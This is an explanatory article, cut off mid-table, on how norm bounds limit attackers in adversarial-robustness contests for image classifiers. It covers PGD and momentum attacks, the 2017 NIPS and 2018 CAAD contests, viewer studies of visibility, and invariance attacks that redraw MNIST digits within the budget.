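# Norm Bounds in Adversarial Robustness Contests: How They Can Be Gamed and What They Leave Untested

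## What is a norm bound, and what is it meant to guarantee?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfinch" or "7". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled pictures. Someone can make these networks return a wrong label by altering a picture slightly in the right way. An input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original is called the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the change that most increased a network's error and found that a barely perceptible one was enough to make it mislabel a picture. The same perturbation could also fool a second network that had learned from different pictures.

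Since 2017 researchers have staged contests in which some teams attack image classifiers and others defend them. These contests need to limit the attacker, because a team that could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would change the classifier's answer every time and prove nothing. The usual limit is a norm bound, which caps the size of the perturbation, the attacker's change to the image. A norm is a formula that turns a list of numbers, here the changes to the pixels, into a single size. The maximum size allowed is called the budget, written ε. Organisers would prefer to require, for instance, that a person not notice the change, or that the picture still show the same thing. They use a norm bound instead because such requirements are harder to write down.

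### Attack, defence and score

A contest starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask for one with every defence, because without it a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want the model to give any wrong label or a particular one. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its learned parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals, though some threat models let the attacker send in pictures and observe the answers. Without such access, the attacker can still try a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a model the attacker has and then using it on the target. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and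 Defences Competition*, put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anything from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data.

The workhorse of white-box attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. One step looks like this:

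$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original picture, x^t the altered version after t steps, y the true label and θ the model's parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the same small step α. If the picture is now too far from the original, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest point of the norm ball B, the set of all inputs that the norm bound allows around x. Suppose the bound limits each pixel's change to 0.3, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. A pixel that started at 0.40 may range from 0.10 to 0.70, and if a step takes it to 0.72, the projection puts it back at 0.70. The attacker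 repeats this many times, usually from several random starting points.

Mądry and colleagues built a defence out of the same procedure. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them, and they wrote it as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation δ, within the allowed set S, that makes the loss L largest. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. Against white-box attacks, the best networks trained this way reached about 89% on MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10,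 a set of small colour photographs. Against weaker black-box and transfer attacks, the same approach gave about 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10.

Because robust accuracy is measured under a given attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it, it is an upper limit on how the model would fare against a perfect attacker. It can also be misleadingly high, because some models have gradients that mislead PGD and similar attacks without making the model any more robust, which is called gradient masking. A certified defence avoids this problem because it comes with a mathematical proof that the model's answer cannot change within the norm ball. However, Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that these proofs tend to be conservative and may fail for a model that is in fact robust.

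These methods all depend on the norm ball. PGD projects perturbed inputs back into it, adversarial training searches it for the input with the highest loss, and a certificate covers only the inputs inside it. If the ball contains the wrong images, the attack, the defence and the proof are all affected by the same mistake.

### Four norms and one digit

Most of the norms in use come from a single formula, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give as

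$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

where v is the perturbation, written out as a list of n changes. With p = 1 this is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs: the L1 norm. With p = 2 it is their straight-line length, the L2 norm. As p grows without limit the biggest entry drowns out the rest, and the L∞ norm is simply the largest single change. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels. Strictly speaking it is not a norm at all (double every change and the count stays the same), but the name has stuck. In a colour picture, where each pixel has three values, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of the three differs.

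Two perturbations of an MNIST digit illustrate the differences. The digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. The first perturbation, the "haze", changes every pixel by 0.3, lightening the dark ones and darkening the light ones so that all values stay in range. The second, the "specks", turns ten black pixels fully white and leaves the other 774 unchanged.

| Norm | Haze (784 pixels by 0.3) | Specks (10 pixels by 1) |
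|---|---|---|
| L0 | 784 | 10 |
| L1 | 784 × 0.3 = 235.2 | 10 |
| L2 | √784 × 0.3 = 8.4 | √10 ≈ 3.2 |
| L∞ | 0.3 | 1 |

An L∞ bound of 0.3 allows the haze but not the specks. An L2 bound of 4 or an L1 bound of 20 allows the specks but not the haze. Some authors prefer RMSE, the root mean square change per pixel value. It equals the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values, so it can be compared between pictures of different sizes. The RMSE is 0.3 for the haze and 0.11 for the specks.

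The haze moves no pixel very far, but its small changes can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) illustrates this with a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. If all weights have the same size m, the haze can move the score by 235.2m and the specks by only 10m. The change in the score grows with the number of pixels even though the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Its one-step attack based on this reasoning, a forerunner of PGD, made one MNIST network misclassify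 89.4% of the altered digits at a budget of 0.25.

Researchers often convert a budget from one norm to another by the arithmetic in the table. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) multiplies an L∞ budget by the square root of the number of pixels, which turns 0.1 on MNIST into an L2 budget of 2.8 and would turn 0.3 into 8.4. The L2 ball of radius 8.4 contains every picture in the L∞ ball of radius 0.3, but it also contains pictures with 70 pixels flipped from black to white. Carlini and colleagues mention that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so the converted budget comes close to letting the attacker replace a typical digit with a different one.

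A single norm and budget still allow the attacker many different changes. An L1 total of 10 allows the ten specks, or a change of about 0.013 to each of the 784 pixels, roughly three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the budget fixed for three L1 attacks and capped the change to any one pixel value. Over 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary (not adversarially trained) model, caps of 32/255 or lower preserved a median 97% of the attacks' success, while the median largest change fell by 80%. Two attacks can thus have the same budget and nearly the same score but produce quite different pictures. Results for adversarially trained models were more mixed, and no single cap worked for all of them.

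### Three purposes for one number

Whether a given budget is a good one depends on what it is for, and the literature contains at least three answers.

One purpose of a norm bound is to guarantee that the change is invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues started from the fact that digital images commonly store 8 bits per pixel value, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should not react to a change smaller than that. An L∞ bound expresses this idea exactly because it limits the change to every pixel value. For this purpose, ε has to be tiny, so that no pixel value changes by more than the camera or file format would have discarded.

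A weaker demand is that the change should preserve the true label, so that a picture of a 3 still shows a 3 however much noise lies over it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, who are critical of the usual contest rules, keep these two demands apart. An "indistinguishable" perturbation must escape detection by a person who compares the picture with the original; a "content-preserving" one may be obvious as long as the content survives. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the second demand as a formula. Let O(x) be the label that people would give to picture x. The norm bound does its job if

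$$O(x^*) = O(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|x^* - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

Norm bounds rely on the assumption that people will still see the same thing in a picture after any change of size ε or less. The definition of a norm doesn't guarantee this. The assumption holds for a given picture only if ε is smaller than the smallest change that would turn it into a picture of something else. That size differs from picture to picture, but contests usually fix one ε for many pictures.

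The remaining purpose, which doesn't depend on human perception, is to make rival attacks compete at equal strength, so that a higher score means a better method and not a bigger perturbation. Shirian and colleagues credit norm bounds with making comparisons reproducible. Zhao calls the norm ball a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity, and values it because it makes the attacker's power explicit. *Tropical Decision Boundaries* sets its L1 and L2 budgets on this basis alone, using sizes at which attacks did about as well as the L∞ attacks.

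The purpose of a bound can change even within one paper. Goodfellow and colleagues first justified the L∞ norm by considering changes too small for a file to record, but they ran their MNIST experiments at ε = 0.25, a plainly visible change of about 64 steps out of 255. In a footnote, they justified this larger bound on the grounds that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and people can easily read the altered digits. The bound was now meant to preserve the label rather than keep the change invisible. That is fine as an experiment, but a reader who remembers only the first justification will think the result shows more than it does.

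Under an L∞ bound of 0.3 the haze is visible at a glance, so the bound does not guarantee that changes are invisible. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read MNIST digits under noise of this size, but they report that on CIFAR-10 noise of 0.2 leaves most pictures completely unrecognisable. At 0.5 the bound no longer ensures that any picture keeps its label, because the attacker can turn every image into a uniform grey rectangle. A contest at ε = 0.5 would still be fair, since every attacker would face the same limit, but nobody would learn anything about the classifiers from it.

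More than a decade after the first papers, authors still differ over which guarantee they claim. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines adversarial perturbations as imperceptible changes, but its formal statement requires only that they lie in a norm ball. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) is more careful and does not claim that its changes are invisible. Its attack uses the full L∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice for photographs. The paper also checks the results with LPIPS and SSIM, two automatic scores of how similar two images look, the first based on neural network features. By LPIPS, the attack changed images about as much on average as a harmless two-pixel crop did, and by SSIM it changed them less. The change was visible on close inspection in a minority of pictures.

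Another way to connect a norm bound to its purpose is to ask people what they can see. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and chose, by majority vote, the budgets at which the noise counted as imperceptible. The budgets differed by norm, and included 16/255 for L∞, 2 for L2 and 20 for L1. The panel was small, and it judged different pictures in a different medium from those in the vision-language paper, but the L∞ budget it accepted is double the one that paper declined to call invisible. That is a good reason not to carry a budget from one setting to another.

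### Inside the ball, outside the intent

A norm bound, like any rule, has a letter (what its text permits) and an intent (the purpose it was written to serve). The letter is easy to check because a perturbation is either inside the norm ball or outside it. A perturbation can also either meet or violate the intent, so there are four cases. In the examples below, the intent is that perturbations preserve the label. The digits are subject to an L∞ bound of 0.3, and the photograph to an L2 bound of 20.

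| | Intent kept | Intent defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the norm ball | Haze over a digit that people can still read | A goldfinch replaced by a pineapple |
| Outside the norm ball | Ten white specks on a digit | A white 3 erased and a white 7 drawn in its place |

Tramèr and colleagues edited a photograph of a goldfinch, replacing the bird with a pineapple, and the change had an L2 norm of 19. When they instead added random noise of the same norm to the original, the goldfinch was still visible. Because the two changes have the same norm, any L2 bound that permits the noise also permits the pineapple. A bound of 20 is large, but not absurdly so, since shifting every value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 16/255 produces an L2 norm of about 24.

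The rule works for the haze and the erased 3. It wrongly allows the pineapple and wrongly forbids the specks, so a classifier may have no defence against specks and never lose a point for it. But the cell a picture belongs in depends on the bound's purpose. If the bound is meant to keep changes invisible, the haze moves to the right-hand column and becomes a failure of the rule, while the rule is right to forbid the specks. If the organisers care only that attacks are equally strong, no single picture inside the ball can defeat their intent, even when a team uses its whole budget on a pineapple.

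Gaming means scoring by satisfying the letter of a rule while failing its intent. An attack does this when its perturbation stays inside the ball and earns points but defeats the rule's purpose. The team need not have planned it, since PGD moves towards whatever raises the loss, and the picture may be scored before anyone looks at it. Defenders can game a contest too, because a model with masked gradients may get a high robust accuracy even though all its errors remain, a short distance from the original pictures. Gilmer and colleagues class adversarial robustness itself as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops being useful once people optimise for it. They had the learned classifier in mind, but teams competing for a prize put the same pressure on a contest's norm bound.

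Openly breaking the rule is different from gaming it. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence claimed to withstand L2 perturbations of up to 1.5. An attacker who defeats it with a perturbation measured in L∞ instead has learned that the defence may be of little help in practice, but has not broken it, because the claim did not cover such attacks. The attacker says so and does not claim to have won under the original terms, whereas in gaming the score is counted as legitimate.

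A breach can also happen by mistake. On the 0 to 255 scale, a budget of 0.3 is 76.5 steps, and a program that saves the attacked picture with whole-number pixel values may round this up to 77, or 0.302, just outside the ball. A larger error would be to enter 8 instead of 8/255 in code that expects values between 0 and 1, which removes the limit altogether. Such mistakes are plausible given how many bugs have been found in attack software. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of published attack programs, reports many coding errors across several libraries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that APGD, a refined version of PGD, achieved the best possible result or close to it in two implementations and did drastically worse in a third. The reported faults made attacks crash or underperform and did not push perturbations past the budget, but they still matter because a weak attack makes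 the defence look stronger than it is.

Organisers can prevent both deliberate and accidental breaches of the bound with a few lines of code. At the 2017 contest held with NIPS, a large machine learning conference, they projected every attacked image back into the L∞ ball before passing it to any defence, as Kurakin and colleagues describe. This does not prevent gaming, because a gamed image is already inside the ball and the projection leaves it unchanged.

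## Can an attack obey the norm bound and still be plainly visible?

An L∞ bound limits how much any pixel value can change. It does not limit how many values change by that much, or what pattern the changes form. An attack that moves every value to the limit has the same L∞ norm as one that moves only a few values that far, but it may be much easier to see. The 2017 contest is the best place to look for visible attacks that obey the bound, because its organisers enforced the bound strictly and published what the leading teams did.

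### The 2017 contest

Google Brain, a Google AI research group, ran the contest for the NIPS conference from July to October 2017. In the non-targeted track, teams submitted programs meant to make unknown classifiers give any wrong label. In the targeted track, the programs had to cause a specified wrong label. Teams in the defence track submitted classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues describe how the organisers collected new photographs to fit the categories of ImageNet, a large public set of labelled pictures. The organisers released 1,000 for practice and kept 5,000 secret for the final.

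Each attack program received the pictures in batches of 100 and had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds a picture. With every batch came an L∞ budget between 4 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, which the organisers drew at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. They then ran every defence on every attacked picture. A non-targeted attack received the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{W}{D \times N}$$

where D is the number of defences, N the number of pictures and W the total number of wrong labels that the defences gave to the attacked pictures. The score is thus the share of wrong answers over all defences and pictures. The size of the perturbation does not appear in the formula. A team that changed a picture by 2 steps when the budget was 16 got no credit for its restraint.

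The final had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its non-targeted attack caused 410,363 wrong answers out of a possible 525,000, a score of 78.2%, compared with 34.6% for the organisers' best baseline. Its targeted attack scored 40.2%, and its defence classified 95.3% of attacked pictures correctly. These scores are averages, and results varied widely by opponent. The winning attack succeeded on only 13.6% of pictures against the defence that resisted it best, and the winning defence classified only 11.8% correctly against the attack that was most effective against it.

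Attackers could neither see the defences nor send them trial pictures, so every entry was a transfer attack. Teams could still make an educated guess about the targets, because training a robust ImageNet classifier from scratch was too expensive for most teams and defenders built on a handful of public models. In *CAAD 2018*, their account of winning the attack tracks of the successor contest, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) report that TSAIL chose its source models mainly by how likely defenders were to use them.

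A transfer attacker also has good reason to use the whole budget. A small perturbation often suffices in a white-box attack because the attacker can tailor it to the target model. Tailoring is less precise against an unseen model, so a larger perturbation helps. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, the TSAIL team's paper on its attack, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) varied the budget from 1 to 40 and found that success against an unseen model grew roughly linearly with it.

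### How momentum fills the norm ball

The plain iterative attack, which is PGD without the random start, moves each pixel value one small step in the direction given by the current gradient. TSAIL's attack moves it in the direction given by a running total of all the gradients so far:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^{t} + \frac{\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y)}{\left\|\nabla_{x^t} J(\theta, x^t, y)\right\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(g^{t+1}\right)$$

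The program keeps a running total of gradients, g, which starts at zero. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss J and divides it by its L1 norm, so that no single step dominates the total. It multiplies g by a decay factor μ, adds the new gradient, and then moves every pixel value by α in the direction of g's sign at that pixel. For the non-targeted track, the team took ten steps of ε/10 each and set μ to 1, which makes g a plain sum. It computed the gradients on eight networks at once by combining their outputs into a weighted average.

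Dong and colleagues added momentum to iterative attacks because these tend to exploit quirks of the source model that other models don't share. Running the plain attack for more steps made it transfer worse. Momentum makes the direction change less from step to step, so the attack is less likely to get stuck on such a quirk. The team generated pictures by attacking Inception v3 with a budget of 16, then tested them on its successor, Inception v4. The plain iterative attack misled Inception v4 on 22.8% of pictures, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues on 28.2%, and the momentum attack on 48.8%.

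As a side effect, momentum also makes the perturbation larger. Suppose the budget is 16, the attack takes ten steps of 1.6, and the gradient at one pixel value is equally strong each time, with signs in the order + + − + − + + − + +. Plain PGD follows every reversal and ends four steps above the start, a change of 6.4. The momentum attack follows the running total of the gradients, which goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. The total never becomes negative, so the attack moves the value up all ten times, to the limit of 16. Over a whole picture, many values that plain PGD would leave partway end up at the edge of the norm ball.

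### Equal under one norm, unequal under another

In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) tested seven attacks that differed in how they turned gradients into steps. They computed the attacks on four source models and tried them on nine target models, always with an L∞ budget of 16. They recorded each attack's RMSE, or root mean square change, which cannot exceed 16 under this bound and equals 16 only if every value changes by the full amount, as in the haze over the digit.

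PGD generally produced pictures with an RMSE of about 7, because its gradients are large at a few pixels and small at most others. Two momentum variants mostly produced an RMSE of about 12. The one-step attack moves every value to the limit, so it reaches the maximum RMSE. For a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of several of the contest's standard networks, the L2 norm is about 518 (the square root of 268,203) times the RMSE.

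| Attack, L∞ budget 16 | RMSE | L2 norm (0 to 255 scale) | L2 norm (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | about 7 | about 3,600 | about 14 |
| PGD with momentum | about 12 | about 6,200 | about 24 |
| One-step attack | at most 16 | at most 8,300 | at most 32 |

Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a larger RMSE, and transfer improved for every attack and every source model. When they instead stopped all seven attacks at an RMSE of 15, nearly all transferred about equally well from any given source model. They concluded that several well-known methods transfer better partly because they make bigger perturbations, and warned that attackers can get round the L∞ measure by making their changes easier to see.

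That conclusion needs some qualification. An RMSE of 15 is close to the ceiling of 16, so the attacks had to push nearly every value to or near the limit. They could differ in little except the direction of each change, so their similar performance is not very surprising. The gap between 7 and 12 also depends on when the attacks stop. In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues stopped every attack at the same loss on the source model, and momentum ended with a lower RMSE than plain gradient descent and transferred slightly worse. Momentum converges faster, so it had probably taken fewer steps by then. Contestants have no reason to stop early, so the larger figure is the relevant one for contests.

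Size cannot be the whole explanation. The one-step attack uses the full norm bound, yet in TSAIL's tests the momentum attack beat it by 20 percentage points with pictures that should have had a smaller RMSE. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) improved on the winning attack by randomly resizing and padding the picture at every step. Combined with momentum, this method succeeded 73.0% of the time against the contest's top defences and baselines, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack.

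More recent measurements separate the size of an attack's changes from the attacker's skill more clearly. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks at 16/255 on 1,000 pictures from the 2017 contest's benchmark and reported nine image-quality scores beside the success rates. One is a logarithmic version of RMSE, and the approximate RMSE values below are calculated from it. Another is LPIPS, which is higher when the picture looks less like the original.

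| Attack at 16/255 | Success rate | RMSE (approx.) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 9.5 | 0.155 |
| Momentum | 42.9% | 11.5 | 0.289 |
| Momentum, with a penalty on reaching the limit | 44.2% | 8.6 | 0.198 |
| Input diversity | 57.1% | 11.5 | 0.296 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 10.0 | 0.214 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 12.5 | 0.293 |

The last two are recent strong attacks. MDCSMEF succeeds almost twice as often as the momentum attack with a smaller RMSE, so a high score does not require pushing every pixel to the limit. PGD still has the lowest LPIPS in the table. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to values at the limit, which they say produce visible colour speckle and ringing along edges. They also summarise a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, who tested 23 transfer attacks at 16/255 and found that almost all of them scored worse than plain PGD on several perceptual measures.

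The third row shows what happened when Dai and colleagues added a penalty to the momentum attack that discourages it from pushing values to the limit. LPIPS fell by 31%, and the success rate rose slightly, so part of the visible noise in the momentum attack did not help it succeed. A contest that counted visibility against a team would have given TSAIL a reason to look for such a change in 2017.

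### Patterns within the budget

The L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms don't depend on where in the picture the changes are. Randomly shuffling the values of a striped perturbation turns the stripes into grain but leaves all four norms the same. Capping RMSE as well as the L∞ norm wouldn't distinguish the two patterns, because shuffling doesn't change RMSE either.

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) exploited this freedom in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*. They attacked classifiers with procedural noise, the computer-generated textures that film and graphics studios use to make surfaces look natural. Their program, which needs no gradients, picks a few parameters, such as the width and direction of the bands, then draws a pattern and adds it to the picture within an L∞ bound of 16. In their opening example, a classifier labelled a photograph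 "tabby cat" with 71% confidence. After they overlaid a pattern of wavy bands, its top label was "shower curtain".

On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the Inception v3 network made errors on 22.3% of the originals. Random noise that moved every value up or down by the full 16 typically raised this only to 27.0%, although its RMSE was about as large as the bound allows. A typical pattern of Perlin noise, one of the two textures tested, raised it to 57.7%, and the best pattern raised it to 73.2%. The same pattern worked on many photographs. For 93.6% of the photographs, an attacker who could try 1,000 patterns on each found at least one that worked.

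The most robust of the five classifiers that Co and colleagues tested had gone through a form of adversarial training, and it was more vulnerable to patterns with broad, widely spaced bands than to fine ones. They suggest that its training had mostly covered fine-grained noise. They also say that broad patterns appear more visible than fine ones at the same norm, although they did not test this on viewers. If they are right, hardening a classifier against fine noise pushes attackers towards perturbations that people notice more easily, within the same norm bound.

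A similar pattern appeared in the contest, although no one designed it. The team iwiwi, fourth in the non-targeted track, trained a neural network to turn a picture directly into an attacked version, with the L∞ limit built into its output. Kurakin and colleagues report that the resulting pictures lost their fine texture and gained shapes like jigsaw pieces. Classifiers labelled them "jigsaw puzzle". The entry scored 76.9%, just behind the winner, and took 76 seconds per batch, compared with the winner's 423.

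CAAD, the contest's successor in 2018, reused the rules almost unchanged. The organisers fixed the L∞ budget at 32, twice the old maximum, and told teams in advance. They also tightened the time limit to 1,000 seconds for 1,000 images, on faster hardware. Sharma and colleagues first entered TSAIL's momentum attack, cut from ten steps to seven to meet the limit, and came seventh in a development round. They then switched to a jigsaw-type network trained to attack at a budget of 16 and doubled its perturbations. They explained that a larger perturbation is better in the non-targeted case.

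The doubled jigsaw patterns fooled the two best defences of 2017 on 100% and 99.9% of the practice pictures, compared with 69.9% and 71.5% for the shortened momentum attack. The entry won. The pattern was so uniform that the team could counter it in its own defence by taking the second answer whenever the top one was "jigsaw puzzle". This raised the defence's accuracy against the team's own attack from 23.8% to 42.0%.

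### What viewers notice

Image-quality scores and example pictures are only indirect evidence that people would see these changes. Several studies have asked viewers directly, and the viewers' answers depend heavily on the attack as well as the size of the norm bound.

In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that adds the same pattern to every picture. They showed ten volunteers with expertise in the field 100 attacked pictures, with bounds from 8/255 to 32/255. At 16/255, the volunteers judged the perturbation invisible 64.5% of the time. At 32/255, the CAAD bound, they could see most of the perturbations, but their ability to name what a picture showed fell by less than 10%.

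*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on attacks against models that take in both pictures and text, compares how visible four attacks are at the same budget of 16. Ten participants each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half had been altered, though all 40 had been, and asked them to pick out the 20 most altered. Participants picked 84% of the AnyAttack pictures, 54% of the SSA-CWA pictures, and about 30% of the pictures from each of two versions of M-Attack.

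Participants had to choose 20 of the 40 pictures, so these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would spot each one in ordinary use. A separate test in the same paper comes closer to measuring that. It mixed 25 pictures altered by the newer M-Attack with 25 clean ones, and participants identified 42% of the altered pictures at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8.

Viewers notice other attacks much more often. For *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged whether single pictures were original or modified. They accepted 91.5% of the clean pictures as originals, but only 19.2% and 11.5% of those from two attacks that alter pixels directly. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) collected more than 30,000 judgements on 20 attacks and found that most of the attacks were not really stealthy to human eyes, though some of the 20 tamper with a model's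 training.

The viewer studies make it hard to treat 16/255 as a threshold of visibility. Most people looking for alterations miss some attacks at that budget, but other attacks are easy to see. The panels were mostly small, and viewers who know that some pictures are altered will look harder than people who don't. This closer scrutiny affects the absolute detection rates more than the gaps between attacks.

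A more effective attack need not be more visible. Dai and colleagues object to comparing attacks at a fixed budget because PGD, which looks cleaner than stronger attacks at 16/255, succeeds only 32% of the time there. The stronger attacks match that rate with much smaller budgets, and their images then score better than PGD's on the image-quality measures. *SCOOTER* (2025), a study of attacks that have no norm bound, also found that fooling many models and fooling human viewers were largely separate goals.

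This is a good defence of the attack methods, but it doesn't justify the contest rule. The 2017 rules fixed the perturbation budget and counted wrong answers, so an entrant could not win by reaching 32% with a fainter perturbation. Teams had no incentive to use a better method to produce cleaner images instead of more wrong answers.

### Did the winners want visible changes?

The winners of both contests appear, from their writing, to have known that larger perturbations help and not to have minded much how the perturbations looked. There is no evidence that they sought visibility for its own sake.

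The clearest sign of awareness in 2017 is a remark by Dong and colleagues that steadier steps increase the L2 norm of the perturbation, which may help it transfer. They offer this as a second interpretation, after the one about escaping the quirks of a source model. Elsewhere they describe adversarial noise as imperceptible to people, and say an advantage of momentum is that an attacker can reach a required success rate with a smaller, less noticeable perturbation. Momentum was also a standard tool for training neural networks long before it was used in attacks. The iwiwi team described the jigsaw shapes in its network's images as an interesting property.

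Sharma and colleagues deliberately made their perturbations larger and said so, but they stayed within a budget that the organisers had doubled. It would be odd to hold the teams to a standard of invisibility that the organisers had apparently relaxed. The case for calling visible noise gaming is stronger for 2017, since Sharma and colleagues say that the limits on perturbation size were there to keep the changes imperceptible. If so, an entry that scored with visible noise was gaming the bound, whether or not its team meant to. If the limits were only meant to ensure that people could still recognise what the image showed, most of these attacks respected that purpose.

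## Can an attack obey the norm bound and change what the picture shows?

Most of the contest attacks that viewers could see still left the subject of the photograph recognisable. A norm bound fails more seriously when it lets an attacker turn the subject into something else, as with the goldfinch and the pineapple, because the original label is then wrong. The scoring programs still compare the classifier's answer with the label of the unaltered picture, so a classifier that correctly identifies the new content loses the point.

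### Too sensitive, or not sensitive enough

Write f(x) for the model's answer to a picture x and, as before, O(x) for the label people would give it. An ordinary attack looks for an altered picture x* that changes the model's answer but not the human label:

$$f(x^*) \ne f(x), \qquad O(x^*) = O(x)$$

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied the reverse, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. An invariance attack changes what people see while the model's answer stays the same:

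$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x)$$

The definition of an invariance attack sets no limit on the size of the change, but the interesting cases for a contest lie inside the norm ball. Unlike an ordinary attack, which works because the model reacts to something irrelevant, an invariance attack works because the model fails to react to something that matters.

The two errors are linked. Suppose the model labels a picture x correctly, and ε is large enough that the norm ball around x contains a picture x* with a different human label. If the model gives x* the same label as x, then f(x*) = f(x) = O(x) ≠ O(x*), so the model is wrong about what x* shows. If it changes its answer, the scoring program records a successful attack, even if the new answer is correct. Better training can't fix this, because the scoring rule itself conflicts with the human labels.

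Jacobsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No perturbation can change that answer, so the classifier is perfectly stable but useless. It would be easy to detect in a contest, because robust accuracy also requires the right label on the original picture, and with ten equally common classes it would score 10%. The problem is harder to detect in more accurate models. In another example, a classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point lies on, where the spheres have radii 1 and 1.3 in 500-dimensional space. It measures the point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the coordinates, and it is still nearly 100% accurate on ordinary test points.

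An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and increase a coordinate the classifier ignores until the point reaches the outer sphere, which takes a move of at most √(1.3² − 1²) ≈ 0.83. The classifier's measurement stays the same, so it gives the same answer, which is now wrong. Ordinary attacks succeed only on outer points, so a contest that used only those attacks would miss the errors made by moving inner points to the outer sphere.

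### Redrawing digits within the budget

Tramèr and colleagues developed this work into an attack on real classifiers. They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which researchers considered norm-bounded robustness nearly solved.

Their program starts with a test digit, say an 8. It shifts, rotates and stretches each training digit that has a different label, then picks the closest match to the 8, perhaps a 3 of similar slant and width. It then changes the 8 to look more like the 3, as far as the norm allows. For the L0 norm, it groups the differing pixels into clusters and changes only some of the clusters, so it can erase the two strokes that close the 8 without redrawing the rest. For the L∞ norm, it uses the full 0.3 or 0.4 allowed. The program takes minutes per picture and doesn't use the classifier under attack. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image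 editor that enforced the bound.

Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were untouched and half altered. The researchers counted a digit's label as changed if at least 70% of the people gave it the same new label. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 untouched digits, so the task itself was easy.

| Attack | Share of labels changed |
|---|---|
| L∞ at 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
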